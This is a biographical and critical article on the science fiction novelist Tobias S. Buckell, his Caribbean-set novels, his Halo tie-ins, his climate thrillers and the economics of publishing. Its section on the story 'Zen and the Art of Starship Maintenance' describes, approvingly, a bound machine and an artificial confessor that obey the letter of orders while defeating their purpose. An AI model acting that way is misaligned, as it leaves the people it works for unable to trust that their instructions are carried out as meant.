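# Tobias S. Buckell: science fiction novelist and writer on the book business

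## From Grenada to a first book contract, 1979–2005

Tobias S. Buckell (born 2 January 1979 in Grenada) writes science fiction and fantasy, and has published twelve novels and about ninety short stories. Many readers know him for adventures in which Caribbean people crew starships and settle colony worlds. Other writers may know him better for his blog, where he reports what authors earn. He had not yet published a story when he started the blog in 1998. He recalled in *Some Ideas For Achieving Your Goals* (2007) that he began it by announcing that he was going to become a published writer.

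### Childhood on the water

Buckell lived on a boat for his first nine years, according to a profile by the novelist Ron Collins, *Focus on Tobias Buckell, Writers of the Future Volume 16 Winner*, posted by Labaqui (2017). The boat had no television. In a March 2005 blog post, Buckell wrote that his mother started him on Clive Cussler's sea thrillers when he was five or six. He liked them better than his school primers because things happened in them, and when he got stuck on a word, she handed him the dictionary. Science fiction was hard to find, and when he once asked someone travelling to the United States to bring him something about the stars, he got a Michael Jackson T-shirt.

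Buckell found Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* on a small shelf on his father's boat. He struggled with *Foundation* but remembered its planet-wide city. *Childhood's End*, in which far superior aliens take charge of the Earth, made him a science fiction reader for good. The family moved to the British and later the US Virgin Islands, and by seventh grade he was reading a book a day, mostly science fiction and fantasy, from whatever the swap libraries had.

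In 1995, when Buckell was sixteen, Hurricane Marilyn destroyed the boat his family was living on. He moved to Ohio afterward and earned an English degree from Bluffton University in 2000.

### Permission to write about the islands

As a schoolboy, Buckell drew spaceships landing in the harbour of Charlotte Amalie, on St. Thomas, but he put no Caribbean people or places in the stories he was writing. He told the science fiction trade magazine Locus in a June 2020 interview, *Tobias S. Buckell*, that he had assumed he could write about the Caribbean in literary fiction but wasn't allowed to in science fiction.

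Two American-born novelists changed his mind. Bruce Sterling sets about a third of *Islands in the Net* in Grenada. Buckell remembered waiting for the characters to finish their tourist excursion and go home, and being amazed when they stayed and a Grenadian character turned up. He also thought he could do better, since he had lived there and noticed that nobody in Sterling's Grenada was eating roti or johnny cakes. He recalled Rastafarians on a space station in William Gibson's *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, though he may have been confusing it with *Neuromancer*, the first book of the same trilogy, where Gibson's orbital Rastafarians figure most prominently. By his account, he went on writing imitative science fiction for a long time afterwards.

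Nalo Hopkinson, the Jamaican-born author of *Brown Girl in the Ring*, helped him more directly. He met her by email while he was at college, and credits her with giving him the courage to put the Caribbean into his science fiction. Buckell's *Bibliography* lists stories in *Whispers from the Cotton Tree Root* (2000), *Mojo: Conjure Stories* (2003) and *So Long Been Dreaming* (2004), all of which Hopkinson edited or co-edited. These were three of his first eighteen published stories, a large share for one editor.

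Buckell, whose father is Black, calls himself biracial. He told Locus that he looks white and passes for white. He didn't need to explain this in Grenada, an island of about 100,000 people, where everyone knew who his father was and strangers of every shade would introduce themselves as second cousins. In the United States, people pressed him to pick a side, and some got angry about it. He would not feel comfortable calling himself Black, given how he looks, and calling himself white would have felt like erasing his father's half of the family.

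Even so, his early protagonists were white men, as was common in the genre. He attributes this partly to his parents' estrangement, which left him growing up among white expatriates whose attitudes to race he absorbed without noticing. He also attributes it to having started out at thirteen by absorbing whatever was in the science fiction he had on hand. In college he looked back at some of this and was horrified. He began adding Caribbean characters, places and bits of island history to his work, and eventually finished a story that combined them.

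By January 2006 he was arguing the point with other writers. A blogger had written that he could not put people of other races into his fiction because he knew nothing about the subject. Buckell replied that, by that reasoning, a writer who had never met a scientist or flown a spacecraft must leave out scientists and astronauts, and Buckell himself, multiracial and raised abroad, could never write a white American. He advised writers to research, ask questions, make an honest attempt and expect to get it wrong the first couple of times. The analogy is effective against the claim that the task is impossible. It is weaker on the harm a failed attempt can do, because a badly drawn astronaut insults nobody, and Buckell says little in his reply about who puts up with the failures.

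When Buckell entered the field, people asked to name its writers of colour usually mentioned Octavia Butler, Hopkinson and Samuel R. Delany. He calculated that if SFWA, the genre's professional association, had matched the US population, its roughly 1,000 members would have included 200 Black writers. The correct figure is about 130, since Black Americans were about 13 percent of the population. The difference barely affects his argument that a reader who dislikes the only Black space opera on the shelf may give up on Black space opera altogether, and that one writer should not have to bear that responsibility.

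### A hundred rejections a year

Buckell said in 2020 that he began sending out stories at thirteen, but in 2005 and 2006 he had put his first serious attempts at about fifteen. By all these accounts, he became systematic about it in college. As a sophomore he realised that his English classes would not teach him how people become writers, so he looked for the answer on internet forums.

Buckell wrote in October 2006 that at eighteen he saved up for a laptop, taught himself to touch-type, and made it a rule to write every weekday and collect at least 100 rejections a year. He skipped classes after working late into the night, and his grades fell from Bs and the occasional A to Cs and Ds. In his junior year he dropped most of his social life and kept a few core friends.

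Buckell later explained the logic of a rejection quota in his 2007 post on goals. A writer can decide to finish a story and submit it, but not to sell it, and a rejection slip proves that he finished and submitted it. (The same post tells would-be novelists to make 1,000 words a week their goal, rather than the novel itself.) The quota is harder to meet than it looks, because most science fiction magazines want a story to be with one editor at a time. If each editor takes two months to answer, a single story can gather six rejections in a year, so a writer needs about seventeen stories in circulation to reach 100.

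Buckell's cover letters mentioned that he was eighteen, had recently moved to the United States and would welcome any criticism, and a fair number of editors wrote back with comments. He taped the rejections to the walls of his dorm room, which alarmed visitors, but he saw them as "a wall of progress".

Buckell put the same pressure on himself in public by posting his submissions and rejections on his blog as they happened, so that readers would see if he gave up. In 2007 he called this a "credible threat", a phrase he took from a television programme whose makers told dieters that they would appear on national television at the end. The label fits his 1998 announcement, although he applied it nine years later.

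Buckell lost half a novel in a hard drive crash at seventeen. By August 2005 he had written more than 100 short stories since the age of fifteen, and his bibliography lists twenty in print by then, or roughly one in five. That is a respectable rate for someone who learned by sending work out, but it may not be typical, because students who did the same and never sold anything are less likely to write blog posts about it.

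### Clarion, and three disputed firsts

In the summer of 1999 Buckell attended Clarion, a six-week residential workshop where new science fiction and fantasy writers write stories and critique each other's work. One student wrote in The Market List's *How I spent my summer vacation* that the prospect of 16 to 20 fellow critics had put him off at first. Working writers and editors take turns teaching. Scott Edelman, the editor of the magazine *Science Fiction Age*, was one of Buckell's instructors, and Edelman (2014) recalled having been a Clarion student himself in 1979. Shortly after the workshop he bought "The Fish Merchant", the story that introduced Pepper, one of Buckell's best-known characters. It ran in the March 2000 issue.

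Sources disagree about three details of what came before and after that sale, and Buckell's own bibliography is part of the trouble.

Buckell's story "In Orbite Medievali" won its quarter of Writers of the Future, the contest for new writers that L. Ron Hubbard founded. The contest runs four rounds a year, with three prizes in each. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Writers and Illustrators of the Future 2000* lists the story in first place for the fourth quarter, under the name Toby Buckell, and the contest's own website also calls him a winner. Both Buckell and Locus understate this by calling the story a finalist, perhaps because first-place stories go on to compete for a grand prize, which Gary Murphy won that year with "Pulling Up Roots".

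Sources also disagree about when Buckell was a finalist for the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer, since renamed the Astounding Award. Buckell gives the year as 2000, but Chicon 2000, the convention that gave out that year's award, named Cory Doctorow, Ellen Klages, Shane Tourtellotte, Kristine Smith and Thomas Harlan as the five finalists. The Hugo Awards' *2002 Hugo Awards* lists him on the 2002 ballot and notes that he was in his second year of eligibility. Jo Walton won. Buckell was also on that year's ballot as webmaster of *Tangent Online*, a review site nominated for a one-time Hugo for best website.

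Reference works, including SF Encyclopedia's *Buckell, Tobias S*, usually give "The Fish Merchant" as Buckell's first story. Buckell himself lists "Waiting for the Zephyr" first. It appeared in a small magazine, *Jackhammer*, in June 1999, nine months before "The Fish Merchant". The Campbell Award rules gave writers two years of eligibility from their first professional publication, and the 2002 award was for new writers of 2000 or 2001, according to ConJosé's *hugo results* (2002). If the administrators had counted *Jackhammer* as a professional market, his eligibility would have ended in 2001. So "Waiting for the Zephyr" was his first published story, and "The Fish Merchant" was almost certainly the first that counted as professional.

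Buckell has written that he sold his first story at nineteen, which would mean before January 1999 and would fit "Waiting for the Zephyr". But he has also said he was nineteen at Clarion, when he was twenty, so the age he gives doesn't settle which story sold first.

### An agent, a novel and how the money moves

In 2001, when Buckell had sold only a few short stories, another author introduced him to Joshua Bilmes of the JABberwocky Literary Agency, and the two chatted politely in a hallway. Hines (2010), in *First Book Friday*, calls the next five years a roller coaster, which ended when Tor published *Crystal Rain*, an adventure on a lost colony world, in February 2006.

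Buckell found an agent first, and the agent sold his book. In August 2005 he urged other writers to try doing the same. An agent knows which editors are looking for what, can show a novel to several of them at once, and understands the contract. Many agents also work on the manuscript with the writer before any publisher sees it, which Buckell said had been good for him.

An agent mostly negotiates a schedule of payments. The fantasy novelist Marie Brennan, waiting while her agent sold her first novel, listed the points still to be settled in Swan Tower's *The Wind-Up*: the size of the advance, its instalments, the royalties, and the territories.

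An advance is money the publisher pays before the book has earned anything. It usually comes in parts, for example a third on signing, a third when the editor accepts the finished manuscript and a third on publication. A royalty is the author's share of each sale. A common scale for hardcovers is 10 percent of the cover price on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5 percent on the next 5,000 and 15 percent after that. The publisher keeps the royalties until they add up to the advance. The book has then "earned out", and the author receives any further royalties. If it never earns out, the author ordinarily still keeps the whole advance. The agent typically takes 15 percent of everything the publisher pays.

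The first hardcover of *Crystal Rain* cost $24.95, according to Author Wars' *Crystal Rain*. At 10 percent, each copy earns about $2.50. With an invented advance of $6,000, the book would earn out at around 2,400 copies, and the money would divide like this:

| Copies sold | Royalties earned | Publisher pays in total | Agent's 15% | Author receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $3,743 | $6,000 | $900 | $5,100 |
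| 4,000 | $9,980 | $9,980 | $1,497 | $8,483 |
| 10,000 | $28,069 | $28,069 | $4,210 | $23,858 |

In practice the money arrives more slowly than this. Publishers usually pay royalties twice a year and hold some back because bookshops can return unsold copies.

An author's earnings also depend on which territorial rights the publisher buys. A publisher that buys world rights sells the translation rights itself and normally credits the author's share against the advance. If the agent sells only English-language rights, each foreign publisher pays the author a separate advance, less a commission that is often higher than on domestic sales. This can matter a good deal for a first novel such as *Crystal Rain*, which later appeared in German, Russian, Czech, Lithuanian, French and Japanese.

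## Caribbean space adventures and a Halo bestseller, 2006–2008

*Crystal Rain* opened a series that Buckell calls Xenowealth and SF Encyclopedia lists as Benevolent Satrapy, after the alien empire that rules most of its universe. The empire stays out of sight in the first book, which is set on a planet that lost touch with everyone else centuries ago. The next two books move into the wider universe, where humans are a poor and barely tolerated minority.

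### *Crystal Rain*: a colony back in the steam age

The founders of the planet Nanagada called it New Anegada, as Orzel notes in *Tobias Buckell, Ragamuffin*. Anegada is one of the British Virgin Islands, where Buckell spent part of his childhood. People of mostly Caribbean descent live on one side of a range called the Wicked High Mountains. The Azteca, who live on the other side, practise human sacrifice and worship an alien species, the Teotl, as gods. The Nanagadans have aliens of their own, the Loa, who share their name with the spirits of Haitian Vodou.

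In *About the Book*, Buckell summarises a Nanagadan legend in which the forefathers "burned the sky" to defeat the Azteca and their gods, and the flying machines fell to the ground. Winter (2015), in *Nostalgia for Infinity*, a doctoral thesis on space opera and globalisation, explains that the event behind the legend was an electromagnetic pulse, which the human resistance set off and which also destroyed the colony's own technology. Railways and airships are now about the most advanced things anyone on Nanagada can build.

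Steampunk is science fiction built around steam-age machinery, usually in a reimagined Victorian Britain. Buckell called *Crystal Rain* "Caribbean steampunk", and the label fits, although the novel is set in the far future and its characters use steam engines because more advanced technology has broken down.

The plot begins when the Azteca invade through a mountain tunnel that took them a hundred years to dig. According to Rambles' *Tobias S. Buckell, Crystal Rain*, the Nanagadans' one hope is the Ma Wi Jung, a starship they know only as a mysterious weapon. The key to it is John deBrun, a sailor who washed ashore 27 years earlier with no memory and has not aged since. An Azteca spy, Oaxyctl, has orders to get the access codes out of him. Pepper, the superhumanly efficient killer from "The Fish Merchant", is also involved.

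The most obviously Caribbean thing about the book is how its characters talk. In a passage Winter quotes, one explains that the settlers had toiled for Babylon, the Rastafarian word for an oppressive power, until "eventually them Babylon-oppress people ran away". The Rambles reviewer thought the dialogue was the real joy of the book and had no trouble following it. Sauve, in *Crystal Rain, Tobias Buckell*, enjoyed it too but warned that the "broken syntax" might distract some readers. "Broken" is the wrong word, since Caribbean dialects have their own grammar, but the warning is fair for anyone who has never heard them.

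Buckell also borrowed from the region's history. The settlers' Black Starliner Corporation recalls the Black Star Line, the shipping company that the Jamaican activist Marcus Garvey founded in 1919. Nanagada's army, the Mongoose Men, recalls the Mongoose Gang, which terrorised opponents of Grenada's first prime minister, Eric Gairy. (A coup removed Gairy in March 1979, when Buckell was two months old, although Winter places the gang's rise after the US invasion of 1983.) The Mongoose Men defend Nanagada, but people in the capital worry that they will seize power. The young prime minister, Dihana, has to fight the invasion while contending with her own council and the Loa.

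Sauve's friendly review still makes the best case against the book. He found the adventure unoriginal and the geography contrived, with mountains that run from sea to sea and can't be crossed or bypassed because the plot needs a tunnel. He advised readers not to examine the background too closely.

*Crystal Rain* was third runner-up for the 2007 Locus Award for Best First Novel. It also reached the preliminary ballot for the Nebula Award but did not become a finalist.

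### *Ragamuffin*: living under the Satraps

Buckell called his second novel, *Ragamuffin* (2007), "Caribbean space opera". Space opera is adventure on the largest scale, and the novel has the genre's faster-than-light starships, galactic empires, doomsday weapons and exotic aliens.

The Satraps, who resemble trilobites and can control minds, rule forty-eight worlds joined by wormholes. They tightly restrict what technology their subjects may develop. Client species rank below them, including the Gahe, who govern the planet where the story starts, according to Prometheus Unbound's *Ragamuffin by Tobias Buckell* (2011). A human organisation, the Hongguo, polices other humans for the Satraps. Most other humans barely get by on the margins of society.

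Horton (2019), in *Birthday Review*, describes the two plots. In the first, a woman named Nashara escapes from a human reservation and tries to reach the Ragamuffins, a scattered people descended from Caribbean islanders whom the authorities call pirates. She is a clone carrying a virus that could let copies of her mind take over the Satrapy's ships. On the way she discovers that the Satraps, who had tolerated humans, may now be planning to exterminate them. In the second plot, the wormhole to Nanagada reopens and more Teotl, the monsters of the first book, come through. This time they are refugees, fleeing what Horton takes to be the Satraps, and they want an alliance with John and Pepper.

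The novel is set 357 years after "the emancipation of humanity", which has done most humans little good. Winter explains that the Satraps gave humans provisional independence but kept control of the wormholes and fuelling stations, and that anyone who acquires forbidden technology can face summary execution. Humans may govern themselves, but they may not own what they would need to leave or to defend themselves. The Caribbean has also had emancipations that left land and trade in the same hands.

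Readers with opposite politics have found their own views in *Ragamuffin*. Triplett (2008) reviewed it for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives the Prometheus Award, and compared the Satraps' technology ban to gun control. He admired the Ragamuffins as tolerant people who fight only for the right to live undisturbed, with as little government as possible. Winter reads the ban as an allegory of global capitalism, in which rich countries keep poor ones dependent, and connects the name "Ragamuffin" with Jamaican gangs that grew up amid the poverty that followed the International Monetary Fund's loan conditions.

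Triplett and Winter both read more into the novel than they need to. Triplett's evidence that Buckell despises collectivism is a remark by Pepper, a hired killer who hardly speaks for Buckell. Winter shows that Buckell knew Jamaican slang, but not that he was writing about loan conditions. Both men are describing people who want to run their own affairs and powerful outsiders who stop them. lwu (2008), a Halo fan who had just read all three novels, took this simpler view in *Books by Buckell*, naming freedom and self-rule as the theme of the whole series.

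Triplett also noted that the League of Human Affairs begins to show its hatred of aliens after helping the Ragamuffins win a vital skirmish. Buckell's rebels therefore have to worry about their own side as well as the Satraps. Pepper agrees with a character who argues that humans must learn to deal with other species without all-out hostility or one day go extinct.

*Ragamuffin* was a finalist for the Nebula Award for Best Novel and the Prometheus Award but won neither. Some lists date the Nebula nomination to 2007, the year the novel was published, while Buckell dates it to 2008. Horton had great fun with the book but found the prose careless in places and the ending too quick. A short notice titled *Buckell, Tobias S. -- Ragamuffin* complains that Nashara has none of the ties to a family and a town that made John so sympathetic, and that the book has lost momentum by the time John returns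 halfway through. Prometheus Unbound preferred *Ragamuffin* to its predecessor, partly because it was a more traditional space opera.

### *Sly Mongoose*: rich and poor in the clouds

*Sly Mongoose* (2008), named after a Jamaican folk song, is set on Chilo, a planet like Venus. The surface is lethally hot, so people live in more than a dozen cities that float high in the poisonous clouds. io9's *The Political Economy of A Zombie-Infested Floating City* describes the wealth gap between these cities. In the rich ones, everyone has a brain implant that connects them to a shared augmented reality. Yatapek, one of the poorest, survives on domed farms, a little tourism, a small mining operation and technology more than a century old.

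Yatapek sends boys down to the surface to maintain the mining machines because the city's old pressure suits are too small for adults, according to Boomtron's *Sly Mongoose by Tobias Buckell Review*. The city calls these boys *xocoyotzin*, "honored youth" in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and their families live among the upper class for as long as the boys fit the suits. Winter adds that the boys starve themselves to stay small. Timas, the teenage hero, is one of them.

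Pepper arrives by jumping out of a spaceship without a parachute, and the crash kills one of Timas's friends. Pepper is the only survivor of a ship whose crew caught a plague spread by bites. The victims grow transmitters from their necks and join a single mind, the Swarm, which becomes more intelligent with each person it absorbs. One of Pepper's allies, the teenager Katerina, is an avatar for the Aeolians, a "hyper-democratic" society that makes its decisions collectively (Boing Boing, 2008). Buckell thus contrasts a group mind that people join by choice with one that absorbs them through infection.

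Reviewers disagree about who is attacking. io9 describes the story as one of post-colonial peoples resisting an alien force that wants to absorb them. Winter writes that the League of Humans is invading Yatapek and using the zombies as a weapon. If he is right, the suspicions that *Ragamuffin* raised about the League were justified, and the danger to a poor human city comes from other humans.

Reviews of this novel, Buckell's third in three years, were mixed. Boomtron called it his best to date. Curled Up With a Good Book ranked it below the first two, saying that Timas failed to connect with the reader and some of Pepper's dialogue was awkward. SF Encyclopedia complains that Buckell's fiction in general tends to settle speculative problems by violence, and this novel does little to counter that criticism, since its hero fights his way through a ship full of zombies.

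### Whether the Caribbean setting matters

Caribbean history matters more to the politics of these novels than to the chase in *Crystal Rain*. The chase, with its amnesiac hero, lost starship and invading army, would probably work just as well with settlers from Norway. But the capital's fear of its own defenders makes most sense to someone who knows what the Mongoose Gang did in Grenada, and the hollow emancipation in *Ragamuffin* drives everything Nashara does.

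lwu thought that the elements carried over from the earlier novels had become frosting in *Sly Mongoose*, and a mining town that uses up its children could be in Wales or Bolivia. But Yatapek's culture comes from the Azteca, so the boy readers are supposed to care about belongs to the people who were cutting out hearts two books earlier. The MIT Press anthology *Uneven Futures* includes the scholar Nicola Hunte's chapter on the novel, "Inhabiting Hostile Futures", in a part called "Revolution".

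DeGraw (2015), in *Tobias S. Buckell's Galactic Caribbean Future*, makes a different argument for the setting. In the first two novels, people of colour fill every major role and the white coloniser of real history is missing, which she considers a positive model of race consciousness. But with the Europeans gone, the human villains are the Azteca, a people modelled on the Aztecs, and the Hongguo, an Asian-inspired police force. Winter defends the portrayal of the Azteca by pointing out that they have a faction opposed to the killing and that Oaxyctl, the spy, is one of the heroes. The aliens also built the religion that demands the sacrifices. That is a reasonable defence of *Crystal Rain*, but Winter offers no similar one for the Hongguo. The dissenting officer whom Horton mentions might serve as one.

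Buckell loved space opera as a child and then realised that "the Bad Guys were my friends", as he put it in an interview that Winter quotes. In April 2014 he told a university class taught by Nalo Hopkinson that he wanted to show diversity in "high-octane adventure". He said his publisher had offered him a larger advance for a magical-realist story about immigration, based on his own early life. He turned it down because he thought writers such as Hopkinson already did that superbly. His choice to keep writing about islanders on starships for less money is decent evidence that he didn't think of the setting as a selling point.

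### Writing for Halo

Buckell's fourth novel, *Halo: The Cole Protocol* (2008), is a tie-in, a book commissioned for a fictional world that someone else owns. That world comes from Halo, Microsoft's video game series about a war between humans and an alliance of aliens called the Covenant.

In a typical tie-in contract, the owner keeps the copyright, approves the outline and manuscript, and can insist on changes. The writer can usually invent characters and places but can't kill a main character from the games or end the war. Before the book came out, lwu argued that Halo's technology is so firmly set that a novelist has to win readers with character.

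Tie-in writers are usually paid differently too. Some get a flat fee, and others get an advance against a reduced royalty because the owner takes a share. On a $15 paperback, for example, a common royalty of 7.5 percent would earn the author about $1.13 a copy, while a tie-in royalty of 2 percent would earn 30 cents. The writer also can't sell film rights or a sequel, but the book has an existing audience.

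*The Cole Protocol* takes place in 2535, early in the war, when human forces are destroying navigation data so that the Covenant can't find Earth. According to Buckell's page on the book, a navy lieutenant, Jacob Keyes, goes on a secret mission to a region where refugees and rebels have built a settlement, the Rubble, out of asteroids. They have made an uneasy peace with a nearby colony of Kig-Yar, one of the Covenant species, and both sides in the war now want to know about it. Three elite human soldiers, Gray Team, are operating in the area, and the Covenant sends a ruthless officer. The Halo setting belonged to Microsoft, but a small community trying to survive between two great powers would fit easily in *Ragamuffin*.

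The novel entered the New York Times list for trade paperbacks, the larger and more expensive kind, at No. 4 on 14 December 2008, according to Locus' *SFFH Books on General Bestseller Lists* (2008). It was still No. 4 a week later and No. 13 on the list of 11 January 2009. Because of this book, he is described on his website as a New York Times bestselling author.

Much of the credit belongs to the franchise. A year earlier, another Halo novel, Joseph Staten's *Contact Harvest*, had reached No. 3 on a New York Times list, according to Engadget's *Contact Harvest debuts on Bestseller List* (2007). Any author Microsoft approved would have started with those readers, but that didn't guarantee they would keep buying for five weeks.

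Buckell returned to Halo with two short stories, "Dirt" (2009) and "Oasis" (2016), and a second novel, *Halo: Envoy*, which Simon & Schuster's Gallery imprint published in April 2017. He had crowdfunded the fourth Xenowealth novel in 2012. In 2026, Buckell listed the Xenowealth books in *My novels* as temporarily out of print and due back soon, and suggested that readers look for used copies.

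## Climate thrillers, short stories and teaching, 2009–2026

Buckell published four novels between February 2006 and November 2008, then none until February 2012. He kept writing short fiction during the gap and has continued since. About sixty of the ninety stories he numbers in his bibliography date from 2009 or later. When he returned to novels, he moved from the far future to a near future wrecked by climate change. He had tried this setting in "Mitigation" (2008), a story written with Karl Schroeder and later reprinted in the climate fiction anthology *Loosed Upon the World*.

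### *Arctic Rising*: who profits from a melted pole

In *Arctic Rising* (2012), the ice cap has almost entirely melted. Oil companies are racing for the last reserves, ships can sail across the Arctic, and countries with Arctic coasts are enjoying a boom they want to protect. The United Nations Polar Guard, which is underfunded and understaffed, polices the region. Anika Duncan, a Nigerian airship pilot in the Guard, tries to inspect a suspicious ship and is shot down by its crew, who are smuggling a nuclear weapon into the Arctic.

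The Gaia Corporation, meanwhile, plans to cool the planet by filling the upper air with tiny floating mirrors that reflect sunlight back into space. The physics is sound in principle, since turning back a little under 2 percent of incoming sunlight would roughly offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The mirrors would not remove the carbon dioxide itself, so somebody would have to keep them up for as long as the gas stayed in the air. Whoever controls the mirrors can also steer them to concentrate sunlight and burn a ship or a city.

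This is a better problem than most thrillers have. Gaia is right about the climate, but nobody gave it permission to act for everyone else. Its opponents, a group of military agencies and companies, can fairly object to a private firm owning such a weapon, but some of them would lose a lot of money if the ice came back. Governments have failed to stop the warming and left the Polar Guard too weak to stop anyone.

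Then Gaia loses control of the mirrors, and the smuggled bomb becomes the only thing that can stop them. SF Encyclopedia's complaint about violent solutions applies here, though the entry says only that the tendency "may mildly mar" his work, and adds that his books seem increasingly focused. I would be a little harsher on this book, because its conflict shifts from who may set the world's temperature to who has the bomb.

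The violence can be defended as part of the subject, because if one group starts cooling the planet without asking, and no court or police force can restrain it, the people who object may well attack it. That defence works for *Arctic Rising* but less well for *Hurricane Fever* (2014), set in the same world, where near-constant hurricanes batter the Caribbean. Roo Jones, a retired Caribbean spy, is raising his orphaned nephew on a catamaran when a package arrives from a murdered colleague, and he sets out after the killers. SF Encyclopedia describes the cast as different, but Roo had a supporting part in *Arctic Rising*. The storms are vivid and the boat handling is convincing, as one would expect from a writer who grew up on boats. But the climate is mostly a backdrop to the chase, and Roo's skills are the violent ones he used as a spy.

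The complaint also leaves out some of the short fiction. "A Militant Peace" (2011), written with David Klecha, is about how hard it is for an international force invading North Korea to keep following its orders not to kill anyone. The story was a finalist for the WSFA Small Press Award.

### *The Tangled Lands* and two later novels

Buckell won his biggest prize for a fantasy with a climate problem. He and Paolo Bacigalupi, a novelist known for environmental science fiction, invented a world in which every spell makes a poisonous bramble grow somewhere else. Magic there clearly resembles burning fuel, since the caster gets the benefit and a neighbour may get the bramble. Each spell is small and often cast for a sympathetic reason, such as curing a sick child, but together they have buried an empire.

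Each man wrote a novella in this setting, and the two came out together in 2010. Buckell's, *The Executioness*, follows a woman who takes up her father's axe and goes after the raiders who stole her children. Each writer added another story for *The Tangled Lands* (2018), which contains all four. The book won the 2019 World Fantasy Award for collections, although Buckell counts it among his twelve novels.

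*A Stranger in the Citadel* came out as an Audible audiobook in 2021, and Tachyon published it in print in 2023. Its heroine, Lilith, is the youngest royal in a city that forbids books, according to *Books*, a set of reviews and blurbs on a University of York website. She meets a librarian whose secrets threaten what she has learned about her world. In 2020, Locus had announced an audio fantasy called *The Musketress*, almost certainly the same novel under an earlier title.

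Buckell wrote *The Runes of Engagement* (2024) with Klecha. It puts modern soldiers among the monsters of epic fantasy, and its publisher markets it as *The Lord of the Rings* meets *Call of Duty*. The two had already tried the idea in a 2015 story, "Rules of Enchantment".

### A robot that has to obey

"Zen and the Art of Starship Maintenance" is probably Buckell's most successful story. It first appeared in the anthology *Cosmic Powers* in April 2017 and was a finalist for the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award and the Locus Award. Five year's-best anthologies reprinted it, and the full text is free online at Lightspeed.

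The narrator is a crab-like machine that repairs the hull of an enormous starship. It used to be human, but 157 years ago it gave up its body and its free will in exchange for immortality and the chance to see the galaxy. Its contract has about two centuries to run before its pension vests. After a battle it finds Armand, the chief executive of a defeated enemy ship, stowed away on the hull. Armand belongs to a movement that holds the original human body sacred, and calls the narrator "robot", a word the narrator has never liked.

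The narrator must obey a chief executive, who outranks a maintenance worker, and must not let anyone die through its action or inaction. These two rules closely resemble the laws Isaac Asimov devised for his fictional robots, and Buckell builds the plot on how they interact.

Armand orders the narrator not to raise an alarm. The narrator reasons that it may override the order to prevent harm, because Armand is badly hurt and secrecy will keep doctors away. Armand replies that exposure would mean certain death and that the narrator would be responsible. The narrator gives in for now, hides Armand and calls in an old favour to get medical supplies.

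The friend who provides them also explains who Armand is. During the battle, Armand moved the crew with biological bodies into shelters and sent the maintenance workers out to make repairs, telling them that the others would die if they failed. Many of the workers were torn apart. Armand used the rule against harm to sacrifice those workers, and is now using it again on another.

But the rule no longer compels the narrator to obey when Armand demands passage to a nearby planet. Capture would lead to a legal process, so Armand is in no immediate danger, and the narrator cheerfully refuses. Armand then has to bargain, and offers a full ownership share in a starship, which is more wealth than the narrator can easily imagine.

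The narrator takes its dilemma to a temple, where an artificial mind exists only long enough to hear one confession. The confessor advises the narrator to accept the share, obey the letter of Armand's orders and find a way around their purpose. It also points out that workers without free will are a security weakness, and suggests worker-owned cooperatives instead. Because the owners wanted a crew that couldn't refuse orders, an enemy owner can climb aboard and start giving them.

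To arrange the escape, the narrator sells its secret collection of souvenirs, which it built up over more than eighty years. Armand checks every line of the escape pod's flight plan, which contains no trap. After the launch, the starship moves slightly, and its enormous mass pulls the pod onto a path that skims a black hole, where time passes far more slowly. Armand will spend a few days inside the pod and land safely, but about 470 years will have passed for everyone else, and the movement Armand fought for will be long over.

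If "a few days" means four, the clocks differ by a factor of about 43,000. A pod with no fuel left could reach that factor only near a black hole spinning at almost the maximum possible rate, but the direction of the effect is right. The narrator's own timetable is less plausible. The narrator hopes to be waiting when Armand lands, after its pension has vested. But it has already told the reader that thousands of years can pass at home while a fast ship travels, so it could easily arrive late.

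The narrator wins without anyone firing a shot, by knowing exactly what its contract forbids, which makes the story the best answer to SF Encyclopedia in Buckell's work. The victory is still an act of revenge, though, and it makes the narrator rich. The confessor's blessing also means little, since the confessor admits that the narrator came to hear it.

The story later gave its name to a collection, *Zen and the Art of Starship Maintenance and Other Stories*, which was a Locus finalist in 2024. Foreword Reviews noted that crews in a few of the stories make sacrifices to save stowaways. The crew member in this story does so only when forced, and then sends the stowaway five centuries into the future.

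"Scar Tissue", published by Slate in May 2020, is a quieter story about a robot. A man recovering from a serious injury is paid to raise one at home, because this kind of mind has to grow up as a child does and can't simply be programmed. At first he thinks he has made a terrible mistake, but the money matters less as the robot grows. The story is about what a parent owes a child, rather than what a worker owes an owner, as in "Zen".

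### Living on visitors

Charlotte Amalie, where the spaceships Buckell imagined as a schoolboy landed, is a busy cruise port. In his story "The Galactic Tourist Industrial Complex" (2019), alien tourists arrive in New York by spaceship, much as cruise passengers arrive in Charlotte Amalie. Tavi, a cynical cab driver, takes them from the spaceport into the city. One of the aliens, high on drugs, jumps out of his cab and dies. Tavi is drawn into a cover-up against his will, and then a relative of the dead alien arrives with a ship that could destroy the world.

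Tavi did nothing wrong, but he could lose his living. The actor LeVar Burton, who read the story on his podcast, introduced it as being about that threat. The cover-up makes sense because a place that depends on tourism has to seem safe, and an honest investigation of one death can hurt its business more than a lie would. Unlike the visitors, the drivers can't go somewhere else.

The Manhattan setting works well because American readers are used to being the tourists, and here they are the people who smile, drive the cab and hope that nobody important gets hurt. The ship that could destroy the world is a blunt way to show the difference in power, and real tourist economies usually suffer slower harm, such as cancelled bookings. But the ship explains why nobody in the story can risk telling a visitor's family to go away. The story was a Sturgeon finalist in 2020.

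### Caribbean futurism

Buckell and the Barbadian novelist Karen Lord had already written about who owns a place and who merely works there. In "The Mighty Slinger" (2016), the very rich want to demolish the damaged Earth and redevelop it. A calypso band fights them with songs, money and the help of a Caribbean political dynasty, spending long periods in suspended animation so that it can carry on the campaign for generations.

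The story reappeared in an anthology made for the Bocas Lit Fest, a literary festival in Trinidad and Tobago that went online during the 2020 pandemic. *Reclaim, Restore, Return* (Lord and Buckell, 2020) contains five reprinted stories and two new pieces. In the introduction, Lord credits Buckell with the name "Caribbean futurism" and explains that he meant a practical collaboration between literature, science and policy rather than a genre label like Afrofuturism. He imagined an institute where writers, scientists and policymakers could meet. Lord thought this ambitious, but they founded the Caribbean Futures Institute in time for the festival, and the institute published the anthology.

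The three verbs in the title name the parts of a programme. Reclaiming means taking control of land, sea and technology. Restoring includes repairing coral reefs and mangroves with existing methods. Returning is for the many people whom storms or poor economies forced out of the Caribbean. Lord also writes that welcoming someone into a home that isn't yours "makes you a servant, not a host", a description that fits Tavi's job.

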